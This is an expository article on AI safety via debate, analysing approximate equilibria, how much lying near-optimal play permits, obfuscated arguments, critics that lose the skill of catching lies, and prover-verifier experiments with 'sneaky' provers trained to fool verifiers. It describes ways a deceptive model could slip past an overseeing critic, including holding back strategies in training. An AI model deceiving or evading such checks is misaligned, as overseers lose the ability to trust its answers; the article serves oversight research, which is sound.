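# Approximate equilibria and imperfect play in AI safety via debate

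## What does debate promise if both sides play perfectly?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them decides which argued better, and the verdict is the reward used to train both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check directly.

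Debate is meant to address a weakness in ordinary training from human feedback, where people rate a system's answers and the system learns to earn high ratings. Raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one end up rewarding plausibility. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. Paying a second physicist to find mistakes in the first one's work changes the incentive. Most of the mathematics on how much it changes treats debate as a game between perfect players, but trained systems do not play perfectly.

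### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Training works by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system plays against copies of itself and adjusts its weights to favour whatever wins. The weights determine the debater's policy, which is how it plays on every question. Because human verdicts are expensive, Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict those verdicts will judge most of the practice games. After training, the system can skip the debate, since a user only needs the opening answer.

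All of this depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question to test in each setting.

A toy game shows how the claim is supposed to work. Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation, and their example can be reduced to three moves: Alice names a place, Bob objects, and Alice replies. Suppose Bali is the better choice for the person asking. Alice gets +1 if the judge sides with her and −1 if not.

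| Alice's opening | Bob's objection | Alice's best reply | Payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Bali is warmer, and a rushed passport takes two weeks | None that convinces | −1 |
| Alaska | Alaska is too far away | The flight is shorter than the one to Bali | +1 |
| Bali | The passport will not arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | +1 |
| Bali | Alaska has better scenery | It is February and Alaska is frozen | +1 |

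Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move, which is Alice's reply. The table already leaves out her bad replies, such as switching to Hawaii, which amounts to conceding. One move earlier, Bob chooses the objection that gives Alice the lowest payoff, so Alaska is worth −1 to her and Bali is worth +1. Alice therefore says Bali on the first move.

The result, +1, is the game's minimax value: the most that Alice can guarantee herself against any opponent, and also the least to which Bob can hold her. A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against one particular opponent. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, and in every Nash equilibrium of this little game Alice tells the truth, because a Bob who responds well beats Alaska every time. (When Irving and colleagues list what they hope follows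 from their central claim, they write of Nash equilibria and not of optimal play, partly because some versions of debate have both sides move at once.)

If Bob has a blind spot and always attacks Alaska for its distance, Alaska earns Alice +1, the same as Bali. Honesty was the better strategy only because Alice could rely on Bob to raise the one objection that worked.

### How much a perfect debate can decide

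To measure what the game can achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H. Fast here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. A judge working alone can settle the questions that H can answer, the class P. With one debater supplying evidence x for the judge to check, the class grows to NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short checkable proofs. Add an opponent who may reply to the evidence, then a reply to the reply, and the condition for Alice to win becomes

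∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Alice wins under optimal play if she has an opening x₀ such that whatever Bob says (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge says yes to question q. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes solving games of polynomial length, because a computer can work through even a huge game tree by backward induction while holding only one branch in memory at a time. Conversely, a textbook theorem shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as such a game. Examples of problems in the class are perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as the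 description of its state stays small.

One of the paper's examples is counting primes, illustrated here with small numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must also say how many are below 8. If she truthfully says four, she is committed to three between 8 and 15, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, claiming two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob picks the first range, which contains only one prime, 11. Alice then claims one prime in 8 to 9 and one in 10 to 11. Bob picks 8 to 9, and Alice has to assert that 9 is prime. The judge, who has only checked additions until now, divides 9 by 3 and sees that her claim is false.

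If the claimed total was false, the claimed sum of at least one half also had to be false, because the two halves had to add up to that total. Four halvings narrowed sixteen numbers down to one, and n halvings do the same for 2ⁿ numbers.

When both debaters play perfectly, a judge who has followed one line of argument has reason to trust a conclusion that rests on the entire tree, because each move carries information about the moves not made. If Alice leaves a premise alone, she had no winning way to attack it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end and learn something about who plays better. This inference depends entirely on the players' strength, so a path chosen by two weak debaters provides very little evidence about the rest of the tree.

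*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under perfect play, a judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the question and transcript to decide anything that debate can efficiently decide. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names the step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation that fits in a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, as the 2018 work did.

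### What a guarantee says, and how it models the judge

Later theoretical work usually has a prover defend an answer while a critic looks for flaws in it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe two properties of a good protocol, meaning the rules of the debate together with the payoffs. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can win whatever the critic does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest critic can win, at least with overwhelming probability, whatever the prover does.

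In both definitions, "can" means that a winning policy exists. If a critic could have caught a lie but did not, the judge is deceived even though the soundness theorem is still true.

The theory models the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. An AI system can follow the written plan for the review, but deciding whether a study has "clear" methodological flaws takes human judgment, so each such decision counts as one query to the oracle. The fewer queries a protocol needs, the more human time it saves. The model is idealized because the oracle answers instantly and never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues listed error-free judges among the simplifications that a richer theory should drop.

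Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) define success in training in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Questions are drawn at random from some distribution, and the protocol assigns each debate a payoff between −1 and 1. The protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he knew the true count in every range. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is infeasible when n is in the hundreds. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) argue that the original framework is limited by its assumption that the honest player can simulate exponentially many steps.

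Debaters with limited resources had a problem in early experiments. In 2019 an OpenAI team staged debates between people over tricky physics puzzles, with one debater assigned to defend a wrong answer. The team aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. Under its rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point out a flaw in it. The dishonest debater could therefore make a very large argument with a small flaw, and the honest debater, sure that something was wrong but unable to find it, could not win. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named these obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

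The standard example comes from cryptography. Let x be the product of two very large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them (the RSA cryptosystem depends on this). A dishonest prover claims that x is prime. To support this, the prover divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, a thousand intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of x.

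At most two of those thousand assertions are false. The critic has run the test, so it knows that at least one is false. But it would have to factor x to reliably find a false assertion, and then the false part of it when the prover subdivides again. So it guesses, and at least 998 times in a thousand the debate moves into an interval where everything the prover says is true.

The prover is no stronger than the critic and does not know where the factors are either. The critic has no better policy available within its computing budget, so the lie survives even though both debaters play as well as they can. This failure differs from Bob's blind spot about Alaska, which more training might have fixed.

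Barnes and Christiano did not expect primality itself to cause problems in practice. An honest debater could probably persuade a judge that a proof about primality tests is much easier to inspect than a search for factors, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about the physics questions, because they managed to build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones. To build one, they supported a doubtful answer with a subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong, then supported that subclaim in the same way, and so on. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only for problems in MA, a class far below PSPACE that contains roughly the problems where a single prover can write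 out a proof for a randomized checker to verify.

Researchers have since recovered part of the loss. The 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of work, but the prover has to write out the full argument in steps that a human could check. In prover-estimator debate, the critic assigns probabilities to subclaims and does not have to locate the flaw. This protocol keeps the step-by-step breakdown for arguments that do not depend on a few fragile subclaims.

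### Near the optimum

These theorems assume optimal play, but Irving and colleagues acknowledged in section 5.5 of their paper that no practical system can reach it, so "what matters is approximately optimal play". They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would try to be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not setting out to mislead. They called this hope "far from a solid argument". They thought someone could probably define and analyze approximate play by adding randomness to the theoretical models. They also expected behavior near the equilibrium to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values making a better argument relative to exposing a flaw.

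They separated the question of whether nearly optimal play is honest from the question of whether training finds nearly optimal play. The first is about the game, and one could in principle answer it without training anything. The second is about the learning algorithm, and finding nearly optimal play would be worth little if the policies near the optimum turned out to be dishonest.

In a forum thread on *AI Safety via Debate* (ESRogs, 2018), Wei Dai asked what a debate would look like if telling the truth is the better strategy, since both debaters should then give the same answer. Irving, in a reply that Wei Dai posted for him, said he shared the dissatisfaction with what was known about near-optimal debates and pointed to section 5.5. He noted that once both sides have given the same true answer, the rest of the game no longer matters. He said the important questions are what happens near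 that tie and whether ties act as an attractor, so that debaters would want to agree even on something slightly wrong.

Wei Dai also described how an honest but imperfect debater might lose. If Alice, the honest debater, has limited resources and states her confidence in many points, she will overstate some and understate others. Bob can then look for the worst overstatement and attack only that. Christiano replied that he was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but he did not sketch a proof.

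Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to spot flaws, but with no lies left to catch, they forget how to catch them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI also acknowledged that there is no guarantee debate will reach optimal play or correct statements.

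Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still listed two requirements for a debate protocol. First, both debaters must be honest at the global equilibrium, where each plays a best response. Second, this must also hold for debaters with realistic computing limits, so that training can reach the equilibrium. Neither requirement, as worded, covers debaters who get close to the equilibrium without reaching it.

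## What counts as nearly optimal play, and how much lying does it allow?

One of the four main claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* is that the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases in any approximate equilibrium of the game. The sketch doesn't give ε′ a value, but a short argument lets us calculate one from how far the debaters are from their best play and how much reward a debater loses by lying when the critic plays well. That argument needs a definition of "approximate equilibrium", and game theory has several, which place different requirements on training.

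### Standards of good play

Let V(A, B) be the prover's payoff when the prover uses policy A and the critic uses policy B, averaged over the questions and any randomness in the debate. The game is zero-sum, so the critic's average payoff is −V(A, B).

The pair (A, B) is an α-approximate Nash equilibrium if neither debater could gain more than α by switching policy while the other stays put:

V(A′, B) ≤ V(A, B) + α for every prover policy A′,

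V(A, B′) ≥ V(A, B) − α for every critic policy B′.

α is the slack, and setting it to zero gives an exact Nash equilibrium. Debaters meet this standard if, at the end of training, freezing either one and training the other as well as possible would raise the other's average payoff by at most α. The standard applies only to play against the current opponent, so a critic can meet it without being able to rebut lies that the current prover never tells.

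Exploitability describes a single policy and not a pair. If v* is the minimax value of the game, the exploitability of the prover's policy A is v* minus the lowest payoff to which any critic could hold it. For the critic's policy B, it is the highest payoff any prover could get against B, minus v*. Adding the two makes v* cancel, which leaves

gap(A, B) = max over A′ of V(A′, B) − min over B′ of V(A, B′).

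Game theorists call this the duality gap, and *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes it as a natural measure of distance from equilibrium. It equals the prover's possible gain from switching strategies plus the critic's. In an α-approximate equilibrium each gain is at most α, so the gap is at most 2α. Conversely, because neither gain can be negative, a gap of at most α guarantees an α-approximate equilibrium, as *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) proves.

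To train for low exploitability, a developer has to look for opponents that beat the finished policy. The safety case sketch proposes such a test for a prover that might avoid good strategies during training so that they aren't reinforced. The developer holds the prover fixed and keeps training the critic against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back. The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the extra training may have missed a better critic.

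In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a policy and the other sees it before replying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the prover commit first because their proof constructs a critic from a given prover. In their α-approximate version, the critic must have a reply within α of the best for every policy the prover might have chosen, and the prover's choice must be within α of the best available, given those replies. This is a stricter requirement on the critic than a Nash equilibrium, because the critic must be ready for lies that the prover isn't currently telling. For training, they recommend several critic updates for each prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against a critic whose reply is close to the best.

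A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is dominant for both debaters in their protocol. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest prover loses to some critic, but which critic may depend on the prover in a complicated way. An honest debater with a dominant strategy does not need to relearn its policy each time the opponent changes. Dominance does not remove the slack, though, because the debater can still play that policy imperfectly.

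An approximate correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of policies. A hypothetical mediator draws a pair and privately recommends one policy to each debater, and neither debater can gain more than α on average by any rule for departing from its recommendations. Averaging the debaters' play over a long run of learning can produce such a distribution. In a zero-sum game, drawing each debater's policy independently from the distribution gives a 2α-approximate Nash equilibrium. But the guarantee covers the whole mixture of policies, so a developer who deploys only the last one can't rely on it.

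Researchers have not settled which standard fits trained debaters. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the questions of how robust alignment proposals are to different equilibrium concepts and whether debate would have different equilibria under models of limited rationality other than limits on computing power.

### The bound on lying

Suppose that some honest policy guarantees the prover an average payoff of at least v against every critic. Suppose also that when a prover answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly, some critic can keep its average payoff at or below v − γΔ. The reward gap Δ is how much reward the prover loses per lie when the critic plays well.

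Now take any α-approximate Nash equilibrium. The prover could switch to the honest policy and get at least v. Since no switch gains it more than α, it must already be getting at least v − α. The critic could switch to the good critic and hold the prover to v − γΔ. Since no switch gains the critic more than α either, the prover must currently be getting at most v − γΔ + α. Together,

v − α ≤ V(A, B) ≤ v − γΔ + α, and therefore γ ≤ 2α/Δ.

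With a slack of 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.2, the prover can lie on at most 0.02/0.2 = 10% of questions. With a reward gap of 0.001, the same slack gives a limit of 0.02/0.001 = 2,000%, so it doesn't limit lying at all. To keep the limit at 10% with that gap, the debaters would have to come within 0.00005 of their best play.

A gap of 0.001 is plausible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a simple recursive debate in which the prover splits a claim into q subclaims at each of d levels, with one flaw hidden at the bottom. A critic who cannot tell where the flaw is and picks subclaims at random finds it with probability 1/q^d, and they give the reward gap the same value. With ten subclaims and three levels, both are 1/1,000. The critic would catch the flaw only about once in a thousand debates, so training would provide very little signal for improvement.

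If the prover could gain at most α₁ by switching policies and the critic at most α₂, the same steps give γ ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/Δ, so a shortfall in the critic's play allows as many lies as an equal shortfall in the prover's. The bound based on exploitability depends only on the prover's policy. A prover that lies on a fraction γ is exploitable by at least γΔ, so γ is at most its exploitability divided by Δ.

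The argument also works for the other approximate equilibria. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading, the same two comparisons give a bound of 2α/Δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these comparisons to prove their theorem about prover-estimator debate. In a correlated equilibrium, the average share of lies across the mixture is at most 2α/Δ.

A designer cannot improve the bound by scaling up the rewards. *Computing Nash Equilibria* notes that multiplying all payoffs by a constant c turns an ε-approximate equilibrium into a cε-approximate one, while adding a constant changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore makes both Δ and α 100 times larger and leaves the bound unchanged. Whether a slack of 0.01 is small or large depends on how much reward a debater loses by lying.

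Both suppositions depend on which policies the debaters can adopt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the players' options as sets of functions, which in practice could be all language models of a given architecture and size. If no model in the prover's set can defend the true answers, honesty does not guarantee v. If no model in the critic's set can exploit a certain kind of lie, the reward gap for that lie is zero. Obfuscated arguments have this effect under the older rules, and reducing α to zero would not help in that case.

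### A game in which the lies survive

A small game shows that an equilibrium can contain as many lies as the 10% upper bound allows. On each question, the prover answers honestly or lies, and the critic checks carefully or carelessly without knowing which the prover chose. The prover's payoffs are as follows.

| | Careful critic | Careless critic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | −0.2 | +0.2 |

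The prover can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by being honest, and it loses 0.2 for each lie when the critic is careful, so v = 0 and Δ = 0.2. In every exact equilibrium, the prover is always honest and the critic is careful often enough to make lying unprofitable, which means at least half the time.

Now suppose the prover lies on 10% of questions and the critic is careful on a random 75% of questions. A lie earns 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.1 on average, so the prover averages −0.01 over all questions. The prover would get 0 by always being honest, a gain of 0.01. The critic would push the prover down to −0.02 by always being careful, also a gain of 0.01. Neither can do better than that, so the pair is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium in which one answer in ten is a lie.

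The lies persist because neither debater would gain much by changing strategy. Lying lowers the prover's reward only slightly, and there are so few lies to catch that checking more carefully would barely raise the critic's reward. Training that does not respond to gains below 0.01 could settle on these strategies.

With payoffs of −0.001 and +0.001 for a lie, the prover can lie on every question against a critic that is always careful. It would get −0.001, and switching to honesty would gain it only 0.001, well within a slack of 0.01. The critic is already playing as well as it can. So when the bound doesn't rule out a prover that always lies, nearly optimal play may actually include one.

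### Small slack and distance from equilibrium

As the example with the tiny payoffs illustrates, a pair of policies can be almost stable, meaning that neither player can gain much by changing policy, and still be very different from any exactly stable pair. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish being "almost at equilibrium" from being near one. They compare the first case to a physical system in which the net force is very small but the resting point is far away.

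They construct games with three or more players and a single exact equilibrium. In these games, players can play almost as differently from that equilibrium as possible, even when their slack is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. One player may nearly always make a move that the equilibrium hardly ever uses.

Debate has two players, since the judge has no payoff, and Etessami and Yannakakis prove a milder result for two-player games. For any such game and any desired closeness, a small enough slack guarantees that the players are that close to an exact equilibrium, and the number of digits needed to write the slack grows only polynomially with the size of the game. But a slack with a thousand zeros after the decimal point takes only about a thousand digits to write, and no training run will reach that precision.

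The relation is simpler still in zero-sum games. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) describes a known result for ordinary, non-quantum games, which is that the duality gap is at least a positive constant times the distance to the nearest exact equilibrium. The constant depends on the game but not on the accuracy, and when it is small, players with little to gain can still be far from equilibrium. The bound on lying has the same form. Its derivation shows that the duality gap is at least γΔ, with the reward gap in place of the constant and the share of lies in place of the distance.

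A debate designer would like a game in which nearly stable play is always close to exactly stable play. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, call this property approximation stability. A game is approximation-stable for a slack ε and a distance D if it has an exact Nash equilibrium such that every ε-approximate equilibrium lies within D of it. (They write Δ for this distance, which is unrelated to the reward gap.) For each player, they measure how much probability would have to move between strategies to turn one policy into the other, and the distance between two equilibria is the larger of the two players' figures.

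Some familiar games, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, do well by this measure. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, a slack of 0.01 means each player's probability of choosing heads is within just over 0.01 of one half. In rock-paper-scissors, the distance is up to four times the slack. If each player has a dominant strategy and loses one point by departing from it, the distance equals the slack.

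Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If a player leaves some strategy unused in an exact equilibrium, having that player use it with probability α gives an α-approximate equilibrium, because play is unchanged the rest of the time and no payoff can shift by more than one point. When the exact equilibrium is honest and lying is the unused strategy, a slack of 1% therefore always permits lies on 1% of questions, however good the protocol (or on half a percent if debate payoffs run from −1 to 1). A better protocol can bring 2α/Δ closer to this rate, but reducing the rate itself requires a smaller slack.

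The literal definition of approximation stability is stricter than debate needs. In the small game above, the critic is careful half of the time in one exact equilibrium and always careful in another, so no single equilibrium is near all the others. This doesn't matter to the designer, because the prover is honest in all of them. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) relaxes the definition so that each approximate equilibrium only has to be near some exact one. The small game meets this relaxed definition, since with a slack of 0.01, every approximate equilibrium is within 0.1 of an exact one.

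Even under the relaxed version, two fixed language-model policies that differ by one comma in one debate are at the maximum distance from each other. For honesty, the relevant measure is the share of questions answered wrongly, and a large reward gap keeps this share small without restricting how the debaters phrase their arguments. Closeness to the exact equilibria also helps only if those equilibria are honest.

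Awasthi and colleagues give another reason to want stability: the payoffs may be slightly wrong. In debate they certainly will be, because a model that imitates human judges assigns most of the rewards. If the model's errors change the average payoff of each pair of policies by at most 0.005, an exact equilibrium of the game the debaters play is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium of the game the designer intended. This is because the errors can overstate the current policy's payoff by 0.005 and understate an alternative's by the same amount. With a reward gap of 0.2, even perfect training would therefore allow lies on 10% of questions.

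### Why slack is an average over questions

So far, slack has meant the gain from changing a whole policy, averaged over all questions. A footnote in the safety case sketch likewise defines the equilibrium over model weights or policies, rather than over the moves in individual debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the game so that each debater chooses a policy before a question is drawn.

This matches how training works, because each update to the weights changes the answers to many questions at once. Testing changes to one answer at a time could also miss widespread lying. Suppose a prover lies on all of a thousand equally common questions, and each lie lowers its payoff on that question by 0.2 against the current critic. Correcting one lie raises its average payoff by only 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002, so the prover would pass a one-answer test with a slack of 0.01. If it can change its whole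 policy, it can gain 0.2 by correcting every lie, so it fails.

Requiring a slack of 0.01 on each question separately would be much stricter. The argument for the bound would then apply to one question at a time, and a prover that always gives the same answer to a question could not lie, because a single lie would lower its payoff on that question by far more than the slack allows. Training does not achieve this because it improves average payoffs, and a debater can fall 0.2 short of its best play on one question in a thousand while hardly affecting the average.

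The protocol of Li and colleagues guarantees that honesty is the best policy on every question, so the designer can show this without assuming a particular distribution of questions. But the protocol does not change what training measures, and a debater with a small average slack may still lie on some questions where honesty would have been better.

The fraction γ also depends on the distribution of questions. If a prover lies only on questions about one programming library, and these make up 1% of the training questions, then γ is 1%. If those questions make up half of the total after deployment, the same policy gives wrong answers half the time. The bound would apply to the new mix of questions only if the debaters were also close to equilibrium on that mix, where each lie about the library counts fifty times as much in the average.

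## Can a player do well on average and still fail at rare points in the debate?

A debater with a small average slack can still play badly on rare questions or at rare moments within a debate. To study those moments, we can treat debate as an extensive-form game, which is played move by move. Its positions form a tree in which each branch is a possible statement and each endpoint, or leaf, has a payoff. A policy specifies what the debater would say at every position, including those that play never reaches.

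Suppose play reaches a certain position with probability p, and the critic's move there loses L compared with its best move. Correcting the mistake would raise the critic's average payoff by pL. In an α-approximate Nash equilibrium this gain is at most α, so L is at most α/p. If α is 0.01, the critic can lose at most 0.05 at a position that comes up in one debate out of five. If the position comes up once in a thousand debates, the limit is 10, which rules nothing out when payoffs run from −1 to 1, because the largest possible loss is then 2.

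The definition's requirement for the prover also restricts the critic. If the critic had no answer to a lie that the prover could tell on every question, the prover would gain a lot by telling it, and the pair would not be an approximate equilibrium. But this gain is also averaged over questions, so a lie that works on one question in a hundred, and raises the payoff there from 0 to 1, raises the prover's average payoff by only 0.01.

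Even an exact Nash equilibrium allows bad replies to moves that nobody makes. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, give a small zero-sum game in which the second player would needlessly lose 5 points after a move that the first player never chooses. At such positions, the equilibrium guarantees only that a player does no worse than the value of the game, so the player may lose everything it gained from an opponent's mistake. The small lying game from the previous section has the same feature. A lie in that game earns the prover −0.2 against a careful critic and +0.2 against a careless one. In one of the game's exact equilibria, the critic is careful only half the time, and any less care would make lying profitable.

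### Equilibria that cover every position

Game theorists have stricter definitions, called refinements, that rule out some of these equilibria. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's policy must be a best response from every position onward, even positions that play never reaches. In the approximate version, a player can gain at most ε by changing policy from any position onward.

This works well when players can see everything that has happened. It can fail when a player doesn't know which of several positions it is in, because there may be no later point where a separate, smaller game begins. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example in which one player plans a move that would be worse than the alternative at every position the player could be in. The plan isn't ruled out, because that player never gets a turn. In principle, debaters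 who take turns and read each other's statements don't have this problem, but Irving and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. A critic that cannot work out which subclaim is false is much like a card player who cannot see the other hand.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) deals with failures at rare points by assuming that players make mistakes. At every position, players must give each available move at least some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of this altered game as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Because mistakes can lead to any position, a bad reply anywhere lowers the player's expected payoff in the altered game. An ε-perfect equilibrium does not take the limit. Every move keeps some probability, but a move that is not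 a best response has a probability of at most ε.

Kroer and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified form of poker with a ten-card deck. They measured how much a player could gain at its worst position, assuming that play had reached it. This figure was about a hundred times higher with two standard methods for finding Nash equilibria than with their method using well-chosen trembles. The best minimum probabilities were between 0.5% and 1%. At 5% or 10%, the forced mistakes made play worse, and at 0.1% the method took a long time to improve play at rare positions. Trembles hardly slowed progress towards an ordinary equilibrium, although they eventually limited how close the players could get.

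Trembles of this size would probably help less in debate. If a critic needs a refutation only after three unlikely moves, each with a probability of 1%, it practises that refutation in about one in a million debates. Most random strings of text are also not plausible lies, so a developer who wants the critic to practise has to supply plausible mistakes for it to refute.

### How a critic loses a skill it doesn't use

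The lying game shows, step by step, how a critic could forget how to catch lies once the prover is honest, as Irving and colleagues feared. The figures below are illustrative. The last column compares a critic that is always careful with one that never is.

| Stage | Lies | Critic is careful | Prover's payoff per lie | Critic's gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 10% | 90% | −0.16 | 0.04 |
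| Lies vanish | 0.1% | 90% | −0.16 | 0.0004 |
| Skill decays | 0.1% | 40% | +0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Lying returns | 10% | 40% | +0.04 | 0.04 |

At first, the prover loses when it lies, so it learns to tell the truth. Once only one answer in a thousand is a lie, being careful raises the critic's average reward by just 0.0004. A gain that small is easy to lose in the noise of training, and updates that improve other skills can overwrite the weights the critic uses to refute lies. When the critic is careful less than half the time, lying again earns the prover more than telling the truth. The critic's reward depends noticeably on its skill only after the lies have returned.

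By the third row, the pair has already left the 0.01-approximate equilibrium, since the prover could gain about 0.04 by lying on every question. The critic's reward gives no sign of this. A developer would have to freeze the critic and train a new prover against it to find out. (Some learning algorithms also cycle without any forgetting.)

The problem is worse if the critic loses reward by checking carefully. Suppose it loses 0.001 per question, perhaps through a penalty on long answers. The critic is then better off being careless when fewer than 0.25% of answers are lies, and the game no longer has an honest equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the prover lies on 0.25% of questions and the critic is careful half the time. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) uses the term "verifier's dilemma" for a similar temptation in blockchains, where participants who should check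 transactions may prefer to skip the work.

A rare weakness may become common, because the prover can learn to steer debates towards it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, concludes that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy in training can find and reproduce them. The evidence is strong only in a narrow set of settings. It includes a reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks but was still exploited by a policy during reinforcement learning. The synthesis also reports that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the policy they check changes, so a critic's good score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well it will do later in training.

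### Keeping lies in training

One remedy is to ensure that some player always argues for falsehoods. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a prover to argue for "yes" whether or not it was correct, and a verifier to give the right answer. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, or of the most convincing patch when there was no sign, and the verifier learned to check that location. Its checks held up even when the researchers froze it and optimized the prover's messages directly to fool it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to fool. This is evidence that a verifier doesn't acquire the skill without opposition, but it doesn't show that a verifier loses a skill it already has.

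Another remedy is to plant errors. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system that pays some participants to carry out computations and others to check them. About once in a thousand tasks, the system forces a participant to submit a wrong result, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't predict which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check all of them. In the lying game, planted lies at this rate would make care worth only 0.0004 per question. Raising the stakes a hundredfold on those questions would make it worth 0.04, the same as if one answer in ten were a lie. The designer would have to give the jackpot without penalizing the prover for a lie it was forced to tell.

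*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* replaces the forced errors with a requirement that several participants each submit a result, so nobody can stay silent. The original debate game is similar in that both debaters state an answer. But stating the right answer does not give a critic practice at refuting a wrong one.

The most relevant experiment, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used language models on grade-school mathematics. It combined a permanent dishonest role, a pool of past opponents and separate training of the verifier, a smaller model that judged the prover's solutions. The team instructed the prover to be "helpful" half the time and "sneaky" the other half. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. In each round, the team trained a new verifier from the same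 starting weights, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.

The team then attacked each verifier with new provers trained only to deceive it. Over five rounds, the attacks generally needed more and more training to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

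These results depended on how the team rewarded the prover. Under an alternative reward that put more weight on giving a right or wrong answer as instructed, and less on being convincing, the verifier's resistance did not rise steadily. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Planted lies in a debate could fail in the same way if they don't resemble the lies the prover would tell on its own.

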